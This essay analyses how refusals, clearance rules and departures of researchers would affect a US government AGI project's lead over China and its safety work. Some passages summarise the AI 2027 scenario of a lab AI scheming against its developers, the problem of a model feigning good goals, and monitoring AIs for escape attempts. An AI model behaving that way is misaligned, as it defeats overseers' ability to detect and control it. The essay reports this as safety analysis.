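In May, DeepMind's British staff tried another way of objecting without leaving when they voted to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). If a merger of the labs took in these staff, as Aschenbrenner expects, they might bring a union that could bargain over how the project used their models.

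### Whose objections count

Turner had first tried to change Google's policy from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner 2026), he explains why he did not organize a mass resignation. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. Ten such people might be enough, he thought, or even just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini.

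Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. In February 2026, more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to him asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with staff from OpenAI and Google. Turner asked Dean to use his position to stop Google's own deal, and doubts that Dean did so. Turner also sent a 25-page proposal for contract terms to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but it had no result before Google signed.

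Turner found the same reluctance outside Google. At a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI in February, nearly everyone raised a hand in favour of a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business freely. The organizers promised to poll their members, but they held no poll and made no statement. This is Turner's account, and he warns that readers cannot verify what he says about private conversations. But the sequence is plausible, and it shows that raising a hand commits people to very little, even when they work on AI ethics.

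Dean left Google that summer, along with three other prominent researchers. Pichai met them several times to try to keep them, but they wanted the fun and freedom of starting a company. No public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. He left for a start-up after months of moral argument had not led him to leave, which suggests that the government should worry at least as much about top researchers' other opportunities as about their objections.

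Turner's view that a few people matter most fits what happened at other labs. Curi reported in October that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence, especially at OpenAI. Some had criticized a political group that supports the AI industry, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Researchers say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to settle with the Pentagon.

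OpenAI disputes part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that the company ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to safety incidents and growing public hostility to AI. Still, a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, so some people in Washington believe that researchers influence the company, and resent it.

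This need not contradict Laura Nolan's view that employees have lost leverage. A company that is cutting engineering jobs can ignore a petition from a thousand engineers and still fear losing five people who know how to fix a failing training run. Similarly, the government could probably replace most of the people who signed the Google letter, but it might have to negotiate with a few of them.

### Pacing the Frontier

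Some of the protests in the second half of 2026 were about how fast the labs were developing AI. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs backed it. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each about that size, 1,000 signers would be roughly 6% of the three labs' combined staff, a larger share than signed the Maven letter at Google.

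A project meant to beat China would have more trouble accommodating these signers than people who opposed particular military uses. A government could promise not to use its models for domestic surveillance and still race at full speed, but it could hardly do so after promising to pace development. The letter doesn't show how the signers would respond to an offer, though, and some might welcome a public project that ended the competition between companies.

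Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and publicly criticized its safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues endorsed his criticism but kept their jobs. They may have thought they could do more good inside, or have had more to lose. Either way, a survey of researchers' opinions would have overestimated how many were about to resign.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying that they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits. In a classified project, mishandling secret information could also be a crime. Researchers who now post complaints on X would have to weigh the risk of prosecution, and most would probably keep their complaints internal.

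### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys reach people who neither sign letters nor resign. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, CSET, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals at American companies on how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral, and about a quarter were negative. They were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses.

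Researchers in a larger survey also distinguished sharply between uses of AI. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences whether they would oppose other researchers working on various applications. 58% were strongly opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 6% to work on military logistics. Respondents had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, and much more in scientific organizations. This fits the Institute for Law & AI's finding that some researchers would accept vetting from one agency but not from another.

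Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and most of their respondents did not work at frontier labs. People who dislike the military may also have been either more or less likely to respond than others. Still, the surveys suggest that the letters drew on a fairly common view that some military uses are acceptable and others are not. A question about "government work" in general would not capture that distinction.

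### Limits the government might accept

The Maven signers objected to the business of war as a whole. By early 2026, the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" were defending Anthropic, which already worked for the military and had offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. Turner told Google's leaders that he did not object to the company working with lawful administrations of either party. He began his campaign after Homeland Security officers killed people in January, and he wanted Google to stop supplying that department.

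Some objectors wanted broader restrictions than these two limits. Mayrhofer rejected work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, and the signers of the April letter at Google opposed military use of the company's models more broadly. But many objectors would probably consider joining a project that accepted the two limits. The government could write them into the project's founding law and have outside inspectors check that officials obeyed them.

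The Pentagon could have accepted much the same limits from Anthropic, but it tried to drive the company out of military work instead. It could refuse Anthropic's terms in 2026 because other labs were willing to supply it. It might be more generous if it needed several hundred particular people and could not get them from a competitor. Groves gave way over uniforms when physicists threatened to stay away.

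### If no rival lab remained

A researcher who disliked OpenAI's deal in March could apply to Anthropic, which had refused similar terms and paid just as well. Someone with scarce skills could therefore resign on principle while giving up little, yet few people are known to have done so. If the government closed private frontier training, the same researcher would have no comparable employer to move to, and even fewer people would probably resign over a particular use. More of them might stay and decline certain tasks, as nine Google engineers did.

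The same change would remove some of what now makes it easier to stay. An employee who worries about autonomous weapons can tell herself that her company's policy forbids them, or that a letter might persuade the chief executive. In a national project, the official who decides how to use the model may be someone she distrusts. Compartmentalization and secrecy would also keep her from learning how others felt. Thousands of Google employees could read the Maven letter on internal networks, but Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos.

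Some people who would only have signed a letter at a company might therefore refuse to join a project. Their number cannot be estimated from the protests, because nobody had to sign a contract with the government or move to a secure site to keep working. The terms would matter most in the months before a merger, while the labs still competed for staff and a researcher could threaten to go elsewhere. During those months, fifty people who run large training jobs could state publicly which conditions they would accept. The government would have good reason to take their letter more seriously than one with a thousand names from across a company, because the signers would be setting conditions for their own next job.

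## What losing researchers would do to the project's lead

Researchers can set conditions only if their departure would deprive the government of something it wants. Most advocates of a national project want to stay ahead of China, and departures could shrink the lead in three ways. The project would do less research each month. It would lose time at the start, while people waited for clearances, moved and learned to work together. And some of those who left might take what they knew to a rival, which would help the rival even if the project did not slow down.

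### A worked example

In this example, two equally strong labs merge into one project. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. The share of researchers the project keeps is the share who meet the citizenship rule, times the share of eligible researchers who get a clearance, times the share of cleared researchers who are willing to join.

In a bad case, half of the researchers are eligible, 90% of those get clearances and 70% of those are willing to work on the project, so it keeps 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 31.5% of them. In a good case, the shares are 95%, 97% and 95%, and it keeps about 87.5%. The bad case assumes that the citizenship rule bars slightly more of a lab's core than the 30% to 45% estimated earlier. The good case assumes that the president exempts nearly everyone. The clearance shares reflect the low denial rates, and the willingness shares are guesses informed by the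 protests at technology companies.

How much this slows the project depends on how researchers and compute (the computing power of its chips) combine to produce progress. Economists often raise each input to a power and multiply the results. Suppose progress is labour^0.4 × compute^0.6. The project has twice the compute of one lab and 2s times its labour, where s is the share of staff it keeps, so its speed relative to one lab is (2s)^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2 × s^0.4. This is 1.26 in the bad case and 1.90 in the good one. Even after losing more than two-thirds of its people, the project would move 26% faster than either lab did before, because it has twice the chips.

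But if every experiment needs a fixed amount of a researcher's time, chips would sit idle when people left. The project's speed would then be 2s, or 0.63 in the bad case and 1.75 in the good one. So in the bad case, whether the merger speeds up research or slows it down depends on whether compute can replace people. The project would fall behind a single lab only if it kept fewer than 18% of its staff under the first formula, or fewer than half with fixed proportions.

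Both formulas overstate the benefit of merging because they are based on the assumption that doubling people and chips doubles progress. Merging labs have often been running similar experiments, and people on large teams get in each other's way. If doubling both inputs raised speed by only about 40%, the first formula would give 1.12 in the bad case and 1.38 in the good one.

### Months lost at the start

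If work also halts for three months while the labs merge, a project running at 1.26 times the speed of one lab would need about 14.5 months from the start of the halt to catch up to where that lab would have been without the merger. At 1.90 times the speed it would need just over six months, and at 0.63 it would never catch up.

A longer halt would take proportionately longer to make up. A contractor's Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average. If nobody could work during that time, a project running at 1.26 would need more than three years to catch up. No sensible government would stop all work for that long. It could let staff keep working in their old offices while investigators processed their cases, but the secrets would be less well protected for most of a year.

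Google's experience suggests that teams can merge quickly, but a nationalized AGI project would face obstacles that Google did not. In April 2023 Google combined its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released Gemini, the first large model the new unit had built. Both groups already worked for Google. Nobody needed a clearance or had to give up shares, and the staff could keep using the same computers. An AGI project would have to combine competitors with different software and chips, and probably move their work onto closed networks.

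### Can chips replace researchers?

The exponent of 0.4 for labour is roughly in line with labour's share of AI labs' spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a company buys its inputs efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third would put the bad case at 1.36. But in ordinary research and development, labour accounts for around 70% of spending, according to American data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An exponent of 0.7 would put the bad case at 0.89, slower than a single lab. The project would match a single lab at an exponent of about 0.6.

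OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports what the company's researchers said they would trade to keep their coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these two losses would hurt equally, the formula implies exponents of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. The answers suggest that the researchers think losing colleagues would hurt a little less than losing the same fraction of their compute. The exponents are inferred from two hypothetical questions, and the close match with 0.4 is partly luck. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the number of people surveyed at 101.

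An exponent measures the effect of a small change in the number of researchers, but in the bad case the project loses a very large share of them. How easily labs can switch between researchers and compute then matters more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers became much more expensive relative to chips over that period. If labs responded by using many more chips per researcher, that would suggest that chips can substitute for researchers.

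Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that when researchers' pay rose 1% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 2.6% more compute per researcher. An elasticity above one means that the inputs replace each other fairly easily, and zero means that labs need them in fixed proportions. But models also grew enormously in those years, so each experiment near the size of the best models needed far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a lab could afford, their estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore support both versions of the worked example.

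They do not claim to know which is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and their headcounts included sales and office staff. They also had to assume that every lab spent a third as much compute on research as on training each year.

With an elasticity of 2.58 and the same weights on labour and compute, speed in the worked example's bad case rises only from 1.26 to 1.38, while with fixed proportions it falls to 0.63. The higher elasticity also implies, absurdly, that a project with no researchers would run at 87% of one lab's speed. Labs had a decade to adjust to changing prices, but a project that lost most of its staff in a few months would have much less time to reorganize its work around the chips, so fixed proportions are probably closer to the truth in the first year.

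In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied German and Austrian university science departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals or buildings to Allied bombing. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the dismissals still reduced their output decades later. Physicists and chemists of the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI researchers do, so the gap would probably be smaller for AI research today.

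### How much depends on a few people

The worked example treats every researcher as equally productive, which is wrong. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers in chemistry and physics and found that about 60% of authors had published only one. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so a small minority wrote a large share of the papers. Later studies have found similar patterns in many fields. Papers are a poor measure of work inside a lab that publishes little, but Alex Turner's view that AI teams depend on a few people is consistent with this pattern.

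Suppose the top tenth of researchers do half of the useful work, and the project loses 12.5% of its staff, as in the good case, including the whole top tenth. It would lose just over half of its research labour. Its speed would fall from 1.90 to 1.50 under the first formula, and from 1.75 to 0.97 if people and chips cannot substitute for each other. In the second case, the project would be slower than one of the labs that went into it, even though it kept seven-eighths of its researchers.

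This probably overstates the damage, because some of what looks like individual talent comes from having the best projects and the most chips, and others inherit both when a star leaves. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found a real but limited loss after 112 leading life scientists died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

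### Would AI do the missing work?

The labs' own figures help test the idea that AI will soon make staff losses unimportant. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In February the figure had been below 1%.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic also said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it had measured, meaning that it did not find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use without anyone involved. The project therefore could not lose 26% of its staff and expect Claude to carry on without them,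 because a person still supervises every task that Claude leads.

OpenAI's figures show where people are still necessary. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

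Agents have contributed less to deciding what to work on. They still rarely did high-level planning as of OpenAI's earlier report, from September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released that month. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents at this for long.

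The most sceptical reading comes from Naam, who calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He had to adjust OpenAI's data to get its figure, and an 80% success rate is a demanding standard. But it is reasonable for a project that has lost its experienced staff, because when agents fail on half their tasks, someone who could have done the work has to identify the failures.

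AI can also speed up research without replacing the people who do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic and found that the company's internal measure of its models' abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the speedup. Naam, who relays the finding, notes that Anthropic made METR remove the strongest evidence from its public report, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speedup to higher spending. Even if METR is right, Anthropic still had its full staff during this period.

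Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI had reached the point where progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, that requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of a model's abilities, to make research at least 15% more productive. They used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between an early 2025 model and a recent one, that is about 9% a point. They think the engineers were very likely too optimistic, but they also think the effect is growing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their data are limited, and the labs could improve them by publishing how they divide their spending.

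AI can make research more efficient without making researchers dispensable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a lab that has a fixed number of human researchers and whose tasks all depend on one another. Better technology lets each chip do more of the work that AI can already do and also shrinks the set of tasks that only people can do. If that set stays large, more efficient agents soon run out of useful work because they have to wait for people to do the rest. A project can safely lose most of its researchers only when that set shrinks to almost nothing.

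In late 2026, losing researchers would still have had a fairly large effect on the project's lead, although those who remained had become more productive. Infobae reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. A project that lost half its researchers would also lose half the people directing those agents. The rest could take on more agents, but more than a tenth of researchers were already running at least 16 at once, and it is hard to check the work of that many.

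The trade-off survey also suggests that moving to a secure site could set the project back. If setting up agents on a closed network took three months, the median respondent would expect the delay to hurt about as much as losing 40% of the team. The government might do better to get the agents working there before moving the team.

This could change quickly. Unless progress stalls, losing many researchers would do much more damage to a project that began in early 2027 than to one that began in 2029.

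### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measures give different results. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, Business Today (2026) reported. But a small difference in scores can still take months to make up, and its size depends heavily on the tests used. In July, Moonshot AI published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 benchmarks that the company had chosen. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

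Tests that developers cannot see in advance show a longer gap. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models, which anyone can download, were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may be training on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so this is indirect evidence of how far behind China is. In mid-November, Mowshowitz wrote that no open model had yet matched the Fable class. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, which puts the open models at least five months behind.

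Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead, and anything from four to ten is plausible. This estimate is based on models that companies have released. A project would also have the labs' unreleased models, though Chinese companies have unreleased models of their own.

The table shows the worked example with a seven-month lead and the three-month halt, assuming that China keeps moving at the pace of one American lab.

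| Case | Speed (one lab = 1) | Months to catch up with one lab | Lead after a year, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good case, compute partly replaces people | 1.90 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Good case, fixed proportions | 1.75 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Bad case, compute partly replaces people | 1.26 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Bad case, fixed proportions | 0.63 | never | 0.7 |

If the project had lost nobody, its lead after a year would have been 13 months. Attrition shortens that lead by one or two months in the good case, which is less than the halt does, and by seven to twelve months in the bad case. With fixed proportions, China would overtake the project after about 14 months. If the lead had started at only four months, China would do so in less than six.

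The assumption about China's pace may also be wrong. Forethought points out that a merger in the West might prompt China to merge its own labs, and China might do it faster and more efficiently. Citizenship would not be an obstacle to giving its staff security clearances, since most of them are Chinese. If China's speed also doubled, the United States would have a smaller lead, even in the good case, than if neither country had merged its labs.

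### Where the leavers would go

The effect on the lead also depends on why people left. Someone who refuses because she thinks a race to AGI is reckless would probably not join a Chinese lab that is racing. A Chinese citizen who wanted to join the project but could not get a clearance might well join one, especially if the government had closed the private labs. In the bad case, exclusion removes half the staff, so it creates far more potential recruits for China than refusal does.

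A researcher who leaves an American AI company can now move to another one or to a Chinese company, and two researchers named Yao Shunyu made different choices. One left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were about 40% of the reason. The other left OpenAI, and Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made him its chief AI scientist that December. The first objected to how his employer talked about his country but stayed with an American company because another good one was available. Under a single national project, a researcher like him would have no other American AGI project to join.

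Most people in his position have stayed so far, as Sheehan and Zhuang found, but a few departures are enough to matter. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 and took charge of its basic AI research. If the two labs in the example had 600 core researchers in total, the bad case would make 300 ineligible. If 3% of those went to Chinese labs, China would gain nine people who had recently trained frontier models.

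The knowledge that departing researchers took with them could be worth months of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, while the compute that labs put into training grows four to five times a year. Together, these multiply a lab's effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. At that rate, a method that doubled efficiency would be worth about three months of progress, as much as the project lost in its halt. The rare tenfold gains that researchers described to Jeremie and Edouard Harris would be worth ten or eleven months, so a single one could erase the project's whole lead.

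These are upper limits, because the rival may have already found or stolen the method, or the method may work only with others that the newcomer never learned. But a method that reduces the number of chips needed would be especially useful to a rival that is short of them.

An expert who leaves can take valuable knowledge to competitors, as a case from the chip industry suggests. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, its Korean competitor. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but Samsung had largely caught up by then, and the ban came too late to help TSMC much. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which began mass-producing a much more advanced generation of chips two years later. Samsung and SMIC also had thousands of other engineers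 and a great deal of money, so nobody can say how much of their progress was due to him.

Researchers who leave as a group can take more with them than those who leave alone. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, which released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. They already knew how to work together, and they soon raised enough money for chips. A team that left an AGI project could try to do the same in London, Paris or Abu Dhabi. This might help China indirectly if the new company published its methods, released its models for anyone to download or had weaker security than the project.

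If the government left some private labs open, many people who refused would work for those instead. The United States as a whole would then lose little of its lead over China, though the project's nearest rival might be an American company.

The law offers only partial protection. American companies can sue over stolen trade secrets, and prosecutors can charge people who copy files, as they did with Linwei Ding. Stopping someone from using what she remembers is much harder. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and some resigned from Chinese companies as a result. A similar rule for AI would not cover foreign visa holders, who are the most likely to leave. Holding them in the country because of what they know would repeat the mistake the government made with Qian Xuesen.

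Paying ineligible researchers to wait, as Google DeepMind has done with some departing staff in Britain, would probably work better. Knowledge of training methods goes out of date, and if the project's lead is seven months, a Chinese lab has already worked out much of what a researcher knew a year ago. Paying the 300 ineligible researchers in the example $5 million each to do no frontier work for a year would cost $1.5 billion. The government could not make them accept, but the payments would cost far less than the project's chips, and the project could still hire anyone who later became a citizen or got an exemption.

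## What losing researchers would do to safety work

Which researchers leave matters even more for the project's safety capacity than for its lead. If the people most worried about dangerous AI are also the most likely to refuse or to lose their access, losing a modest share of researchers overall could remove much of that capacity.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites surveys in which safety researchers rated the dangers of AI higher than other machine-learning researchers did. Someone who thinks a race to AGI could kill everyone has a strong reason not to join one. If she joins anyway, she is more likely than her colleagues to object to particular decisions, and officials who fear leaks may treat her as a security problem. As researchers like her leave, those who remain have fewer allies, so they may leave too or stop objecting.

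The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar pattern in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Their complaints would also have done the most to improve it.

Suppose a project has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and loses 200, including half the safety staff. Of the 800 who remain, 50 work on safety, so their share falls from 10% to 6.25%, and the number of other researchers per safety researcher rises from nine to 15. If the 200 departures had been spread proportionally across the project, 80 safety researchers would remain.

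Exclusion differs from refusal because the citizenship rule applies regardless of a researcher's views. Suppose the rule bars 30% of a project's 100 safety researchers and 30% of its 900 others, and then 40% of the remaining safety researchers and 10% of the remaining others refuse. The project keeps 42 safety researchers and 567 others, and the safety share falls from 10% to 6.9%. The citizenship rule doesn't change the share, but it removes 30 safety researchers, while refusal removes 28. Persuading all the objectors to join would therefore recover only about half of the lost safety researchers.

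Many worried people work outside safety teams. Jacob Coxon, for example, trained models, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. If worried people left every team, safety teams' share of the staff would fall less than in these examples. But the project would also lose engineers who might have spotted a problem during training and reported it.

### The departures from OpenAI

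The best-known loss of safety staff happened at a private company, OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, said that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 were left by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers later left too.

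OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in September 2024. On these rough figures, the people in Kokotajlo's count fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%. Much of the growth was in products and sales, so their share of the research staff probably fell less.

Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, and he counted only people who worked on long-term risks, not those who worked on the safety of its current models. He could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record. Nobody had asked these researchers to get a clearance or take a pay cut, so a safety team can lose nearly half its members in a few months simply because they no longer trust their leaders.

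How much this matters depends partly on how dangerous AGI is. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think fears of AI threatening humanity are overblown. But Goldman points out that researchers working on AGI safety also developed some of the best ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. Even a government that dismissed the larger fears would want people who could do that.

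Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company, so the field as a whole did not lose them. If a single project had replaced the private labs, the three could not have continued the same work elsewhere in the country.

Later evidence is patchy, because the labs do not regularly publish how many people work on safety. In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, which advised on readiness for AGI. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weak evidence about technical safety research.

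Two people are known to have left Google over its military work after the April 2026 deal, and one of them, Alex Turner, was a safety researcher. Safety researchers are a tiny fraction of Google's staff, so his departure fits the selection argument, but two departures are too few to establish a pattern.

### How tighter security could push people out

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the government deliberately removes safety-minded staff from OpenBrain, a leading American lab. In May 2027, the lab's contract with the Defense Department requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most get one in time, but some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their positions, and "AI safety sympathizers get sidelined or fired outright". Officials fear that these sympathizers will become whistleblowers.

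In the story, losing these people hurts the project only somewhat, because AI already does most of the research. The purge also misses a spy, who is not a Chinese citizen and goes on passing secrets to Beijing. OpenBrain later builds an AI that schemes against it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute this to the difficulty of telling whether safety methods have worked and to leaders who won't give up enough performance for safety, rather than to the dismissals. Even a full safety team might have made little difference without the authority to delay a training run.

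The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is a story and cannot show that officials would behave this way. The clearance guidelines do not treat worry about AI as a reason to deny a clearance. A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could more easily decide that the critic no longer needed access to a particular programme, without having to prove her untrustworthy.

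Safety can be hard to separate from security, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that managers had been unhappy with him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders could hear both accounts, but they might not have if the document had been classified.

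### Why safety staff might join

A government project could also appeal to safety researchers, including those who left a lab because of commercial pressure. Leike's complaint was about products, and a project funded by Congress would not need to launch any. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project could set a single threshold for pausing development, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it.

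But competition with China could create the same pressure, and attrition would make it worse. In the worked example's bad case with fixed proportions, a seven-month lead shrinks to less than one month after a year. A safety team that asked for a three-month delay would then be asking the government to fall behind China. Losing researchers of any kind can therefore harm safety by leaving less time to be careful.

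Britain offers some evidence that safety researchers will work for a government. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited leading technical staff although it pays less than private companies. But AISI looks for dangers in other developers' frontier models and is not racing to build its own. Its success suggests that an American project could more easily staff a separate testing body than a safety team within the effort to build AGI.

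### Could AI do the safety research?

OpenAI's superalignment team planned to rely on AI for much of its work. In July 2023 it set out to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, to work out how to make more powerful models do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it.

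The team tested part of the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023). People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what it could do when trained on correct answers. The results were much worse when they trained it to predict which replies people would prefer.

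The researchers could measure how well their method worked because they knew the correct answers, but nobody has such answers for whether a model more capable than its testers is hiding its intentions. *AI 2027* describes the same difficulty. In its scenario, OpenBrain uses one model to help align the next, but the first model could be behaving well either because it has learned the right goals or because it is waiting for a chance to act on different ones.

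Automation also doesn't change the balance between safety and other research if it speeds up both equally. In the example with 50 safety researchers and 750 others, doubling everyone's output leaves the ratio at one to 15. To get back to one to nine, AI would have to make safety researchers two-thirds more productive relative to their colleagues. It seems more likely that AI will at first speed up other research more than safety research, because a program can check whether new code runs faster but can't easily check whether a model is honest.

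Faster research also creates more work to review. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that if AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on oversight. She proposes a hard limit on how much AI can speed up the project's research. If the project lost half the people who could review this work, it would have to lower that limit or review less of the work.

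Automated safety research still depends on the people a project might lose. The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had 12 authors, seven of whom had left the company by the end of August 2024.

### Whether to stay or leave

Safety researchers disagree about whether someone who thinks a lab is reckless should work there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even a handful of worried employees could do useful work at a lab whose leaders cared little about the danger. They could take precautions that require few resources, such as monitoring the lab's AI systems for attempts to escape. On his view, a researcher who leaves may give up one of the few positions from which anyone could reduce the risk.

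The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was joining the company to help shape its models' character, although he thought the technology it was building had a substantial chance of destroying humanity's future.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Goldman that he did not regret joining OpenAI but wished he had left sooner. He warned those who stayed about groupthink, because what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most colleagues think and on everyone's incentives. Hans Bethe had helped with the hydrogen bomb partly because he hoped to argue for disarmament from inside, but he too changed his mind, and in 1995 he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons.

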